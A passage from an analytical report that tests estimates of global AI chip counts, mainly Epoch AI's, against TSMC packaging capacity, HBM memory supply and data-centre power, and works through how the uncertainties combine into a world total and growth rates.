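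### What size of error the check can catch

TechInsights' count of 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs for 2023 fails the packaging check most clearly. If all of these were flagship chips, at 29 per wafer, they would have needed 130,000 wafers, more than TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity that year by de Vries-Gao's figures. Nvidia's share of that capacity was enough for at most 1.6 million flagship chips, so at least 2.1 million of the GPUs must have been cheaper cards that don't need CoWoS. This supports the explanation suggested by the low average price of the GPUs in the count.

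The check also casts doubt on an early forecast. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) reports that in August 2023 JP Morgan expected TSMC to produce 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s that year. Nvidia's entire estimated allocation would not have been enough to make that many, even if Nvidia had made no A100s.

This check doesn't catch smaller errors. By October 2025, Epoch AI's Blackwell count was 460,000 packages lower than the number Nvidia disclosed. At B200 rates, adding those packages would require another 41,000 wafers and $1.7 billion of memory, raising the four designers' use in 2025 to about 93% of CoWoS supply and 95% of HBM supply. Supply would be tight but sufficient, so the check can't show which count is right.

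The packaging check also would not have caught the error in Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate, which was about 900,000 chips too high for 2025. If 17 Trainium2 chips fit on a wafer, as Chan and colleagues estimate for the newer Trainium3, the extra chips would have needed about 53,000 wafers. CoWoS use would then have been about 95% of capacity.

### How independent the check is

Epoch AI's revenue-based count of Nvidia's chips and its figure for packaging supply don't use each other's results, so nothing forces them to agree.

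The HBM supply figure is better supported because it rests largely on statements from the memory makers. But the check is done in dollars, so it depends on the price of memory. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. If memory prices for every chip were off in the same proportion, the four designers' use of HBM in 2025 would range from 84% to 102% of supply.

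The evidence for CoWoS supply is thinner. Epoch AI's year-end figures come mainly from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a SemiWiki forum post that draws on the industry newsletter SEMI Vision. Nenni wrote it before 2025 began and labels the 2025 figure an estimate. SemiMedia gives the same range and customer shares, so it is almost certainly repeating the same estimate. It also reports a separate TrendForce forecast of 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Using that forecast would lower the four designers' share of CoWoS from 87% to about 81%.

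By contrast, Chan and colleagues at Morgan Stanley put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at only 32,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. With that figure, estimated CoWoS use in the last quarter of 2024 rises from 98% to about 115% of capacity. Use can't exceed 100%, so if the capacity figure is right, the chip counts or their timing must be wrong.

TSMC's statements support the estimated growth rate of capacity, but they don't confirm its level. TrendForce reports that a TSMC executive said in August 2026 that capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years. Estimates that were all 20% too high would show the same growth rate.

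The banks' wafer estimates may share sources too, since Morgan Stanley bases its estimates on what it calls checks of the Asian supply chain, and JP Morgan also surveys the industry.

Some inputs depend on an assumed chip count. Epoch AI's estimate that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make was based partly on Nvidia shipping 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwells, so it isn't independent evidence of how many Nvidia shipped. The newer component model avoids this by using a price per packaging wafer, $17,000 for Blackwell. That price is also uncertain. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) cites a Taiwanese press report that TSMC's CoWoS wafers sell for about $10,000 on average.

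The simulation doesn't fully capture errors of this kind. In an earlier version of the model, Epoch AI drew each input independently, so an overestimate of one often offset an underestimate of another. Inputs that share a source are more likely to be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI also estimated the four designers' use of CoWoS at over 90% in that version, so changes to the method alone can move the result by several percentage points.

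### Packaging estimates for 2026

In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia's packaging to need 595,000 wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By May 2026 its forecast had risen to 875,000, while JP Morgan's was 700,000, as iTiger reports.

The two banks' GPU estimates may be closer than these totals. Chan and colleagues assign 150,000 of the 875,000 wafers to Nvidia's Vera processors, networking chips and other products. That leaves 725,000 for the main GPUs, close to JP Morgan's total, which may also include some other products. Counting all 875,000 wafers as GPU wafers would overstate Nvidia's GPU output by about a fifth.

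The supply figures also need updating. Nenni's post gives 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, but Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000. Capacity also becomes a less reliable guide to output once it catches up with demand. TSMC's executive said in August that the company was very close to meeting demand, and Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, describes an earlier case in which AMD and Broadcom gave up CoWoS capacity because their own demand was weak.

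Chan and colleagues' wafer forecast implies 5.46 million B300s and 2.08 million Rubins in 2026, or about 7.5 million packages in total. That is slightly more than the 7 million left in Huang's forecast for November 2025 to the end of 2026. Chan and colleagues also expect TSMC to package about 2 million H200s, even though Nvidia already had 700,000 in stock. If Nvidia can't sell these H200s in China or elsewhere, a count based on packaging could exceed one based on sales by as many as 2.7 million chips.

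## Checking the counts against electrical power

An accelerator can't run without electricity, which limits the number of chips in operation:

chips running × power per chip ≤ power available

Unlike packaging, power doesn't limit how many chips Nvidia can make or sell, because buyers can store chips until a site is ready. If there isn't enough power to run all the chips in a sales count, this casts doubt on the count only if the chips without power aren't in storage.

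### From chip power to site power

A chip's rated power is the most it should draw at full load. The rest of the site is added in three steps:

site power = chips × rated power × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the accelerators. IT overhead covers the switches and other machines that connect the servers. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For Nvidia's GB200 rack, Epoch AI puts the three factors at 1.53, 1.14 and 1.4, so a site needs 2.44 times the rated power of its chips. For large operators such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database uses a peak PUE of 1.2, which lowers the multiple to 2.09.

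A Blackwell package in one of these racks has a rated power of about 1,200 watts:

| What the figure covers | One package | Rack of 72 | 3 million packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.2 kW | 86 kW | 3.6 GW |
| Whole servers | 1.8 kW | 132 kW | 5.5 GW |
| All IT equipment | 2.1 kW | 151 kW | 6.3 GW |
| Whole site at peak | 2.5–2.9 kW | 181–211 kW | 7.5–8.8 GW |
| Whole site on average | 1.5–2.3 kW | 109–169 kW | 4.5–7.0 GW |

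The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, provides a check on these factors. Oracle said in December 2025 that it had delivered 96,000 GPUs there. The technology writer Ed Zitron reports that the two finished buildings have about 103 megawatts of IT load each. Their combined load divided by Oracle's GPU count is 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, as in the table.

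Older chips such as the H100 need less power. In the *Estimation* notes for its list of GPU clusters, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the other IT equipment, which gives about 1.3 kilowatts for a 700-watt H100.

Much contracted capacity doesn't exist yet. CoreWeave had 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power at the end of 2025 but added only 260 megawatts of active power in the fourth quarter. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, advises treating data centres' announced capacity as a sign of what is planned, not as a forecast of peak demand.

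Even a company's operating power capacity can be a poor guide to how many AI chips it has. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of capacity, of which only about 2 were for AI chips.

### Could the United States power its Blackwells?

In late 2025 the X user kakashiii111 argued that the United States didn't have enough data centres for the Blackwells that Nvidia said it had shipped. *RE: Data Centre news* (2025), a post on a British investors' forum, repeated the argument. It took Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs and assumed that 65% to 70% of them, or 3.9 to 4.2 million, went to the United States. These would need about 8.5 to 11 gigawatts. But the country added only about 8.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the Blackwells would fit only at the low end of that range, and only if the new data centres held nothing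 else.

The requirement works out to 2.2 to 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, which is about right for a package and its share of the site's overhead. The argument was a reasonable objection to 6 million packages, but Huang's 6 million were dies, and Nvidia had shipped only 3 million packages. For 3 million packages, the same calculation gives 4.3 to 5.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's factors give slightly more, 4.9 to 6.2 gigawatts, which is still less than three-quarters of the new capacity.

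Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 3.4 million Hoppers outside China between January 2024 and October 2025. If the United States received the same share of those, the Hoppers there needed another 3.4 to 4.2 gigawatts, bringing the total to between 8.3 and 10.4 gigawatts, not counting TPUs or Trainiums.

The post doesn't specify whether the 8.5 gigawatts is IT load or the power of whole sites. If it is IT load, the Blackwells and Hoppers would fit, since together they need only 6.9 to 7.4 gigawatts. If it is whole-site power, they could exceed it by almost 2 gigawatts. But some Hoppers went into buildings that existed before 2024, and American companies also install chips abroad, as Oracle has done in Batam, Indonesia. Any remaining gap is too uncertain to cast doubt on the shipments.

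### Zitron's case that most Blackwells were in storage

Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, made a more careful version of the argument in May 2026. He accepted that Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages but believed that no more than a million were running and the rest were in warehouses. He spent a week looking for data centres that had broken ground in 2023 or 2024 and since opened, and found very few. In his view, Nvidia was selling chips long before its customers could use them.

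His power figures contain two mistakes. He gives 3.6 gigawatts as the IT load of 3 million Blackwells, but that covers only the chips. The full IT load is about 6.3 gigawatts, which makes his case stronger. He also converts 2.96 gigawatts of Microsoft's IT load into 284,600 H100s, or 10.4 kilowatts each. A server with eight H100s draws that much, so the correct number is about 2.3 million H100s.

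Two months earlier, Zitron had estimated in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* that North America brought about 3 gigawatts of IT load online in 2025. At $30 million of equipment per megawatt, that would use $90 billion of hardware. He estimated that American customers had bought about $135 billion from Nvidia's data-centre division in the year to January 2026, so about a third of what they bought was still uninstalled.

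The 3-gigawatt figure is at the low end of the available estimates. It relies mainly on the property firm CBRE, which counts only occupied, revenue-producing capacity. Quarterly figures from another firm, Avison Young, add up to 5.4 gigawatts, but they include unfinished buildings that already have tenants. Zitron had good reason to prefer the stricter definition, but he acknowledges that CBRE's total leaves out Columbus, Ohio, a major centre of construction. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone would account for about 0.6 gigawatts if each of its roughly 714,000 Trainium2s needs about 850 watts of IT power.

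Some delay between sale and installation is normal, and Epoch AI assumes three months. Nvidia earned about a third of that year's data-centre revenue in the last quarter, so a three-month delay would leave roughly a third of the year's chips uninstalled at the end of January. The delay doesn't explain all of Zitron's gap, because the 3 gigawatts also had to power chips bought in late 2024.

Delay is a weaker answer to his claim in May. By then, Nvidia had shipped all 3 million Blackwells at least six months earlier.

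The best evidence against that claim comes from individual sites. Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates for late May 2026 include about 2.6 million H100e at five places: Abilene, Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, Meta's Prometheus and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. If all of these chips were Blackwells, there would be about a million of them, and the claim would leave none for any other site in the world.

Zitron disputes some of these estimates. He puts the Fairwater site in Wisconsin at no more than 117 megawatts, based on a 2023 permit application, while Epoch AI's estimate would require roughly 375 megawatts of IT load. For the Atlanta site, he adds up the backup generators in the permits. Epoch AI warns that permits can be out of date and that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than their peak load. It also expects about one in five of its own estimates of a site's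 IT power to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Zitron says Epoch AI listed Colossus 1, his main example, at 425 megawatts instead of about 300, which would be an error of about that size.

Lists of announced projects also miss a lot of construction. The research firm Sightline estimated that only about 5 gigawatts of the US capacity due in 2026 was under construction. In June 2026, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) criticised this estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reporting that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, but they also document delays. For example, a site in New Jersey had about 25 megawatts running at the end of 2025 instead of the promised 100.

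### Chips that buyers have but can't plug in

Some chips are certainly in storage. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails in which Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. Amazon was keeping some of them in warehouses because the data centres lacked power. A spokesperson called this "best business practice".

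At HSBC's price of $3 million per rack, $3 billion a month is 1,000 racks, or 72,000 packages. If Amazon stored every rack for three months, it would have about 216,000 packages waiting at any time. That is roughly a tenth of what Nvidia probably sells in a quarter, and the emails don't show that Amazon stores all of its racks.

Rental prices are mixed evidence of how many chips were idle. 龙 reports that the hourly price of a B200 had risen about 40% since January, which suggests that running chips were scarce. By late November, though, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Chips in unsold servers are another group that Nvidia may have sold but nobody is using.

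The evidence that Microsoft's chips are idle is weaker. Zitron (2026) reports in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that a source's data showed about 2.2 million chips at the company, which he calculates represent 1.993 gigawatts. He believes most of Microsoft's GPUs are in inventory. But his power figure works out to about 900 watts per chip, less than an H100 needs with its share of the server, so it probably covers only the chips.

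The chip count isn't evidence of a large shortfall either. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. The same share of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025 would be about 1.3 million, fewer than Microsoft's 2.2 million. The comparison is rough because the 2.2 million probably includes later purchases and may include older chips.

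### How much of the fleet is at known sites

Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites now in its database of AI data centres hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In September 2026 its *AI data centers* page gave 44% for 86 sites. The older list in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10% to 20%.

The known share was smaller at the end of 2025. The latest estimates for each site before then total about 3.8 million H100e, a quarter of the 15 million or more that Epoch AI estimated had been sold. The site estimates date from June 2026, and Epoch AI has added sites since.

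These percentages can't confirm the sales counts, because Epoch AI calculates them by dividing the computing power at known sites by its own estimate of chip sales. If the sales estimate were twice as high, the 46% would become 23%, and neither percentage would show whether the estimate was right.

The site estimates also depend partly on sales data, because Epoch AI often infers which chips a site holds from its own estimates of chip sales, as it did at Horinger.

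The power estimates are more independent, because they come mostly from cooling equipment, permits and company statements. The 96 sites have about 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity, enough for roughly 7 million Blackwells or 12 million H100s. If the sites are full, the world must have at least several million accelerators. This check can reveal a count that is too low but not one that is too high, because the extra chips could be at sites that nobody has identified.

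### Comparison with electricity estimates

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts. That figure excludes the power used by the rest of the servers and the data centres, though The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) doesn't mention this. Another Epoch AI estimate multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include them, giving about 30 gigawatts for all chips sold by the end of 2025. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), AI was using tens of gigawatts by mid-2026.

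Both of Epoch AI's January figures come from its chip counts, so they can't be used to check those counts. The same problem affects de Vries-Gao's packaging-based estimate of AI's electricity use.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) provides a more independent comparison. It estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, as reported in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that averages 17.7 gigawatts.

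Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts is the peak requirement at the end of the year, so it needs three adjustments:

1. If the requirement doubled during 2025, it averaged about 22 gigawatts.
2. If chips started running three months after sale, the average for running chips was about 18 gigawatts.
3. At 60% to 80% of capacity, those chips and their sites drew 11 to 15 gigawatts.

The IEA's figure is 20% to 60% higher than this, so it does not suggest that Epoch AI counted too many chips. The IEA may have included more equipment, such as older accelerators or ordinary servers in AI-focused data centres.

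The comparison can't settle the argument about storage. Two million idle Blackwells would have lowered the 2025 average by only 1 or 2 gigawatts, because Nvidia shipped many of them late in the year.

The IEA's electricity estimate may not be fully independent of the accelerator counts. Estimating the electricity used by IT equipment requires some estimate of how much equipment exists, and shipment data is an obvious source for that. Our World in Data notes that the IEA doesn't publish a detailed breakdown of its method.

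Electricity estimates also disagree. S&P Global puts electricity use by all data centres in 2025 at 788 terawatt-hours, while the IEA puts it at 485. Cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P includes, probably accounts for 150 to 200 terawatt-hours of the difference. The remaining 100 to 150 is almost as large as the IEA's entire figure for AI. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have said that companies disclose too little for anyone to make reasonable projections of AI's energy demand, according to FlowingData (2025).

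### What size of error would show up

Three of the inputs alone make the result uncertain by a factor of about 1.85, the product of their separate effects. Whether average use is 60% or 80% of capacity changes the result by a factor of 1.33, whether peak PUE is 1.2 or 1.4 by 1.17, and a three-month delay by about 1.19. Electricity data could therefore reveal an error in a count of the world's accelerators only if the count were wrong by roughly a factor of two.

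That is enough to catch the mistake of counting Blackwell dies as packages, but not the smaller errors that Nvidia's and Amazon's disclosures revealed. The 460,000 Blackwell packages missing from Epoch AI's count would need 1.2 to 1.3 gigawatts at peak. The 1.1 million Trainium2s that Epoch AI counted by mistake would have needed about 1.1 gigawatts. Each amount of power is only about 4% of the 30 gigawatts Epoch AI estimates for the whole fleet.

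## Adding the estimates into a world total with a range

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that designers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but it gives no range. Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips imply a range of roughly 18 to 23 million, though its width depends on how much the errors in those estimates cancel out.

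### From a price range to a range of chips

A revenue-based count multiplies and divides its inputs:

units = revenue × share of sales ÷ price

This makes percentage errors easier to work with than errors in dollars or chips. If the errors in the inputs are unrelated, the variances (squared standard deviations) of their logarithms add up:

Var(ln units) = Var(ln revenue) + Var(ln share) + Var(ln price)

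Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 in 2023 at $27,000 to $35,000. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is √(27,000 × 35,000), or about $30,700. The ends are 12% below and 14% above it. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so one standard deviation of the price is:

ln(35,000 ÷ 27,000) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.079, or 7.9%

For July to September 2023, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that Nvidia sold 219,000 to 307,000 H100s. By the same formula, that is a standard deviation of 10.3%. Nvidia reports its revenue, so most of the uncertainty that doesn't come from the price probably comes from the H100's share of sales:

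√(10.3² − 7.9²) = 6.6%

The larger error dominates because the formula squares both errors. Even if Nvidia published the H100's exact share of sales, the standard deviation of the count would fall only from 10.3% to 7.9%.

Epoch AI gets its intervals for Nvidia, AMD and Google from Monte Carlo simulations instead of this formula. Each simulation run uses a random value for every uncertain input to calculate a count. The median count is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. The simulation can handle inputs that the formula can't, such as shares of production that must add up to 100%.

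Prices in all three models are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A price is as likely to be 1.2 times the central value as to be the central value divided by 1.2. Until January 2026, the AMD model treated every price within its range as equally likely, and the TPU model used an ordinary bell curve. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data reports that the switch to log-normal prices had only a minor effect.

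The ranges for Huawei and Trainium2 are based on judgement, and a note in the sales table describes the ranges for Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled".

### Whether errors cancel from quarter to quarter

Epoch AI's quarterly medians for H100s and H200s in 2024 add up to 2.67 million. The range around that total depends on whether an error in one quarter tends to recur in the others.

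| 2024 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 467,000 | 551,000 | 647,000 |
| April–June | 552,000 | 649,000 | 762,000 |
| July–September | 676,000 | 791,000 | 930,000 |
| October–December | 580,000 | 681,000 | 797,000 |
| Year, if errors are independent | 2.46 million | 2.67 million | 2.89 million |
| Year, if errors move together | 2.28 million | 2.67 million | 3.14 million |

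The standard deviations for the four quarters are about 55,000, 63,000, 77,000 and 66,000 chips. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is:

√(55,000² + 63,000² + 77,000² + 66,000²) = 131,000

If the errors move together, nothing cancels, and the standard deviations add up to 261,000. For anything in between, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two quarters:

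Var(total) = (1 − *ρ*) × 131,000² + *ρ* × 261,000²

The correct range is probably closer to the wide one. Epoch AI uses a single price range, $25,000 to $32,000, for all of 2024. If the real average price was near the bottom of that range, the counts for all four quarters are likely to be too low. Errors in the H100's share of sales are less closely related from quarter to quarter, because Epoch AI takes the share from Nvidia's separate comments on each quarter. If the quarters share only the price errors, the correlation between them is about 0.6 and the range is 2.3 to 3.0 million.

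Epoch AI's written methodology doesn't specify whether its simulation uses the same price error in every quarter, but the published table contains some indirect evidence that it does. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so the row for July to September 2025 blends two fiscal quarters, while the incomplete row for October uses only one. If the errors in the two fiscal quarters were independent, blending them would make the July to September interval about 25% narrower than October's. But for the B200, the 95th percentile is 1.36 times the 5th in both rows.

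Epoch AI therefore either made the errors move together or interpolated each percentile separately, which has the same effect. Adding the table's percentiles gives the widest of the ranges above, but the simulation's range for a full year could be narrower.

In a later model of how much computing power AI companies use, Epoch AI explicitly set a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2024 and 2025. Both figures came from reporting by The Information, so a mistake about what counts as cloud spending could affect both.

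Errors can also offset each other. If Epoch AI assigns a chip to the wrong quarter, one quarter's count is too high and the next one's is too low, but the annual total is right. This is one reason Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its component data recommends relying on annual totals when a single quarter looks surprising.

### Adding the designers together

The next table adds up the January 2026 sales data for each designer, with the Trainium2 count reduced to Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. The data ends between September and December 2025, depending on the designer.

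| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Range in H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 9.6–13.4 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 |
| Amazon | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.9–1.2 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Total | 19.6 | 17.3 | |

If the errors in the estimates for the five designers are independent, the total ranges from 15.3 to 19.7 million H100e, or from 12% below the central estimate to 14% above it. Applying these percentages to sales up to the end of 2025 gives the range of 18 to 23 million. If the errors all moved together, the first range would widen to 14 to 21 million. That is too wide, because the estimates rest on mostly different evidence. For example, a mistake about the price of an H100 has little to do with a mistake about Broadcom's profit margin.

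Nvidia accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in this total. Better information about Huawei would matter for estimates of China's computing power but would hardly narrow the world range.

The calculation still assumes that all errors within one designer's count go in the same direction, which isn't quite right. Revenue that Epoch AI wrongly assigns to one Nvidia chip is missing from another, so the errors partly cancel. For example, reassigning 5% of compute revenue for February to October 2025 from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the unit total by only 75,000. The errors cancel less in H100e, and that total would rise by about 140,000.

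### Why a second analyst may add little

Averaging two estimates can reduce the error, but only as far as their mistakes are different. If each has a standard deviation of *σ* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

Var(average) = *σ*² × (1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2

The standard deviation of the gap between the two estimates also depends on the correlation. It equals *σ* × √(2 × (1 − *ρ*)). The table shows both results for two analysts whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 10%.

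| Correlation | Error of the average | Typical gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the two analysts usually agree closely, but their average is barely more accurate than either estimate.

Suppose two analysts both use the H100 price range above but estimate the share of sales independently. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.6, and averaging their estimates reduces the standard deviation from 10.3% to 9.2%. Averaging a hundred such estimates would still leave the full price error of 7.9%.

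The inputs to Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 overlap less. One estimate starts from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed and gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The other divides reported cloud spending by rental prices and gives 1.64 million, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If their errors are independent, a weighted average gives 1.70 million, with a range of 1.36 to 2.13 million. On a logarithmic scale, that range is about 20% narrower than the first estimate's interval. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would be only about 4% narrower.

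Epoch AI relies on the electrical estimate rather than averaging the two, because the spending estimate needs more assumptions to turn a year's spending into computing power on one date. The spending estimate is also 32% higher than the electrical one for the end of 2024, so their close match a year later is partly luck.

### Errors outside the intervals

An interval covers only the uncertainties included in the model. In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of all working Nvidia data-centre chips at about 3.9 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.7 million. It calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling its list of AI clusters, which captures uncertainty about the mix of chips but not about the other assumptions. The total ranged from about 3 to 5 million when Epoch AI varied the rate at which chip prices fall, and also when it varied the delay between sale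 and installation.

The world total also leaves out some chip designers. If they accounted for 10% of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI thinks unlikely, they would add about 2.3 million H100e to the end-2025 total, nearly as much as the gap between the central estimate and the top of the range.

Evidence on individual companies suggests a smaller number. Intel's 2025 target for its Gaudi 3 chip was 200,000 to 250,000 units, each roughly equal to an H100, but Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025 and probably missed the target. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

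Older chips make little difference to the end-2025 total. The February 2025 estimate puts Nvidia chips installed before 2022 at about 330,000 H100e, less than 2% of that total. Retired chips, which are still counted in the total, also make little difference. All the Nvidia and Google chips in its data that were sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so the total would fall by only 8% even if every one of them had been scrapped. The number of physical chips would fall by more, about 3.2 million.

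The delay between a chip's sale and its first use has a larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, but 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and said later that year that it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chip, which would lengthen the delay. A range for chips in use has to include this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty in chips sold.

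Mistakes in code and data are harder to allow for. The bug in Epoch AI's Nvidia prices is one example. Another affected its data on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of smaller owners by subtraction:

other owners = total sold − chips of the named owners

Epoch AI failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, so its ownership data counted them under both Oracle and "Other". This inflated the world total in that data by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The sales total didn't contain the mistake. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction on 15 April 2026, and the two totals have matched since then. Comparing them earlier would have revealed the problem, since every chip sold should have exactly one owner.

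A 5% error falls well within a range of plus or minus 13%, so the range does not reveal it. A wider price range would not have helped to find it either.

### How the choice of unit changes the total

By late 2025, the number of chips sold and their computing power in H100e were both close to 20 million, but only because the average chip in the table above happens to count as 0.89 H100e. Measured in B200s, which count as about 2.5 H100e each, the end-2025 total would be about 8 million.

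Each designer's share also depends on the unit. Nvidia made 48% of the chips but accounts for 66% of the computing power. Google's share is 29% when counted in chips and 18% when measured in computing power.

The H20 is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of them by October 2025, but at 0.15 H100e each they add only 224,000 H100e to the total. Chinese buyers paid about $12,000 for an H20, almost half the price of an H100. That price may partly reflect how few alternatives they had, but it also suggests that peak operations per second understate what the chip was worth to them.

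A different number format would usually make little difference. Epoch AI explains that halving the precision of the arithmetic typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so the ratios between chips stay about the same. Epoch AI's January sales data implies 0.674 H100e per Trainium2 chip, and its later documentation on AI companies' computing power gives 0.656, a difference of only about 25,000 H100e across 1.4 million chips.

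### From 4 million to 20 million

Epoch AI has published three main totals: 4 million H100e of Nvidia chips in February 2025; over 15 million for five designers, which The Decoder reported on 8 January 2026; and 20 million sold by the end of 2025. These totals cover different sets of chips, so not all of the fivefold increase is growth.

Epoch AI used a different method for its February 2025 estimate. It took the mix of GPUs in its list of AI clusters, which covered about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and scaled it up to cover the rest. It counted each chip from three months after its sale and subtracted chips that had probably failed. The later totals don't include the three-month delay or subtract failed chips.

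The January sales data is enough to separate the changes approximately. The launch figure of over 15 million is consistent with sales through September 2025, which total 15.8 million without the TPU revision made later in January.

| Step | Million H100e | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips running, February 2025 estimate | 3.9 | |
| Older Nvidia chips left out or re-estimated | −0.4 | scope and revision |
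| Nvidia chips sold in late 2024 but not yet counted as running | +1.2 | scope |
| Other four designers' chips sold by the end of 2024 | +1.9 | scope |
| Sales by all five, January–September 2025 | +9.2 | growth |
| Launch of the sales data, January 2026 | 15.8 | |
| TPU revision | +0.7 | revision |
| Trainium2 revision | −0.6 | revision |
| Sales, October–December 2025 | +4.5 | growth |
| End of 2025 | 20.4 | |

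The sales figures for the last quarter come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that uses the same H100e measure. In the chart, Nvidia accounts for 2.96 million of the 4.5 million H100e and Google for 976,000.

New sales therefore account for about 13.7 million of the 16.5 million increase, and changes in scope for most of the rest. The TPU and Trainium2 revisions nearly cancel out, so the published total looks more stable than the estimates behind it.

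The old and new methods agree well on Hopper chips. The February 2025 estimate has about 3.0 million H100e, and the newer sales data gives 3.1 million at the same date. They differ more on the A100's generation, where the earlier estimate has 0.8 million H100e and the newer data gives 0.3 million. The newer data leaves out chips sold before 2022, but these account for less than half of the difference.

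### Doubling times of ten, seven and nine months

Epoch AI's published growth rates also measure different things. A doubling time follows from the annual growth factor *g*:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

| Doubling time | Growth per year | What is growing | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 2.3-fold | computing power of working Nvidia chips | since 2019 |
| Seven months | 3.3-fold | computing power sold each quarter by five designers | since 2022 |
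| Nine months | 2.5-fold | computing power sold each quarter | since 2024 |

The ten-month doubling time describes a stock, while the seven- and nine-month doubling times describe additions to it, so the three figures don't form a single trend in which growth sped up and then slowed. The difference between seven and nine months comes mainly from the starting date. A trend that starts in 2022 includes the surge in Nvidia's H100 sales in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

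Changes in scope have a smaller effect. The seven-month trend includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, when Epoch AI's data for them begins. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of the cumulative total as of early 2024. However, the trend uses quarterly sales, and the three companies account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024.

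A trend fitted to the January data from April 2022 to September 2025 gives 3.9-fold annual growth for all five designers and 3.6-fold for Nvidia and Google alone. The new entrants therefore shorten the doubling time by about half a month. Both rates are above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Adding the incomplete quarters at the start and end of the data lowers the five-designer rate to 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI may have included them.

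Stock and additions can also grow at different rates in the same year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power added was 2.7 times as much as in 2024. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year from then on, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its annual growth would gradually approach 2.5-fold.

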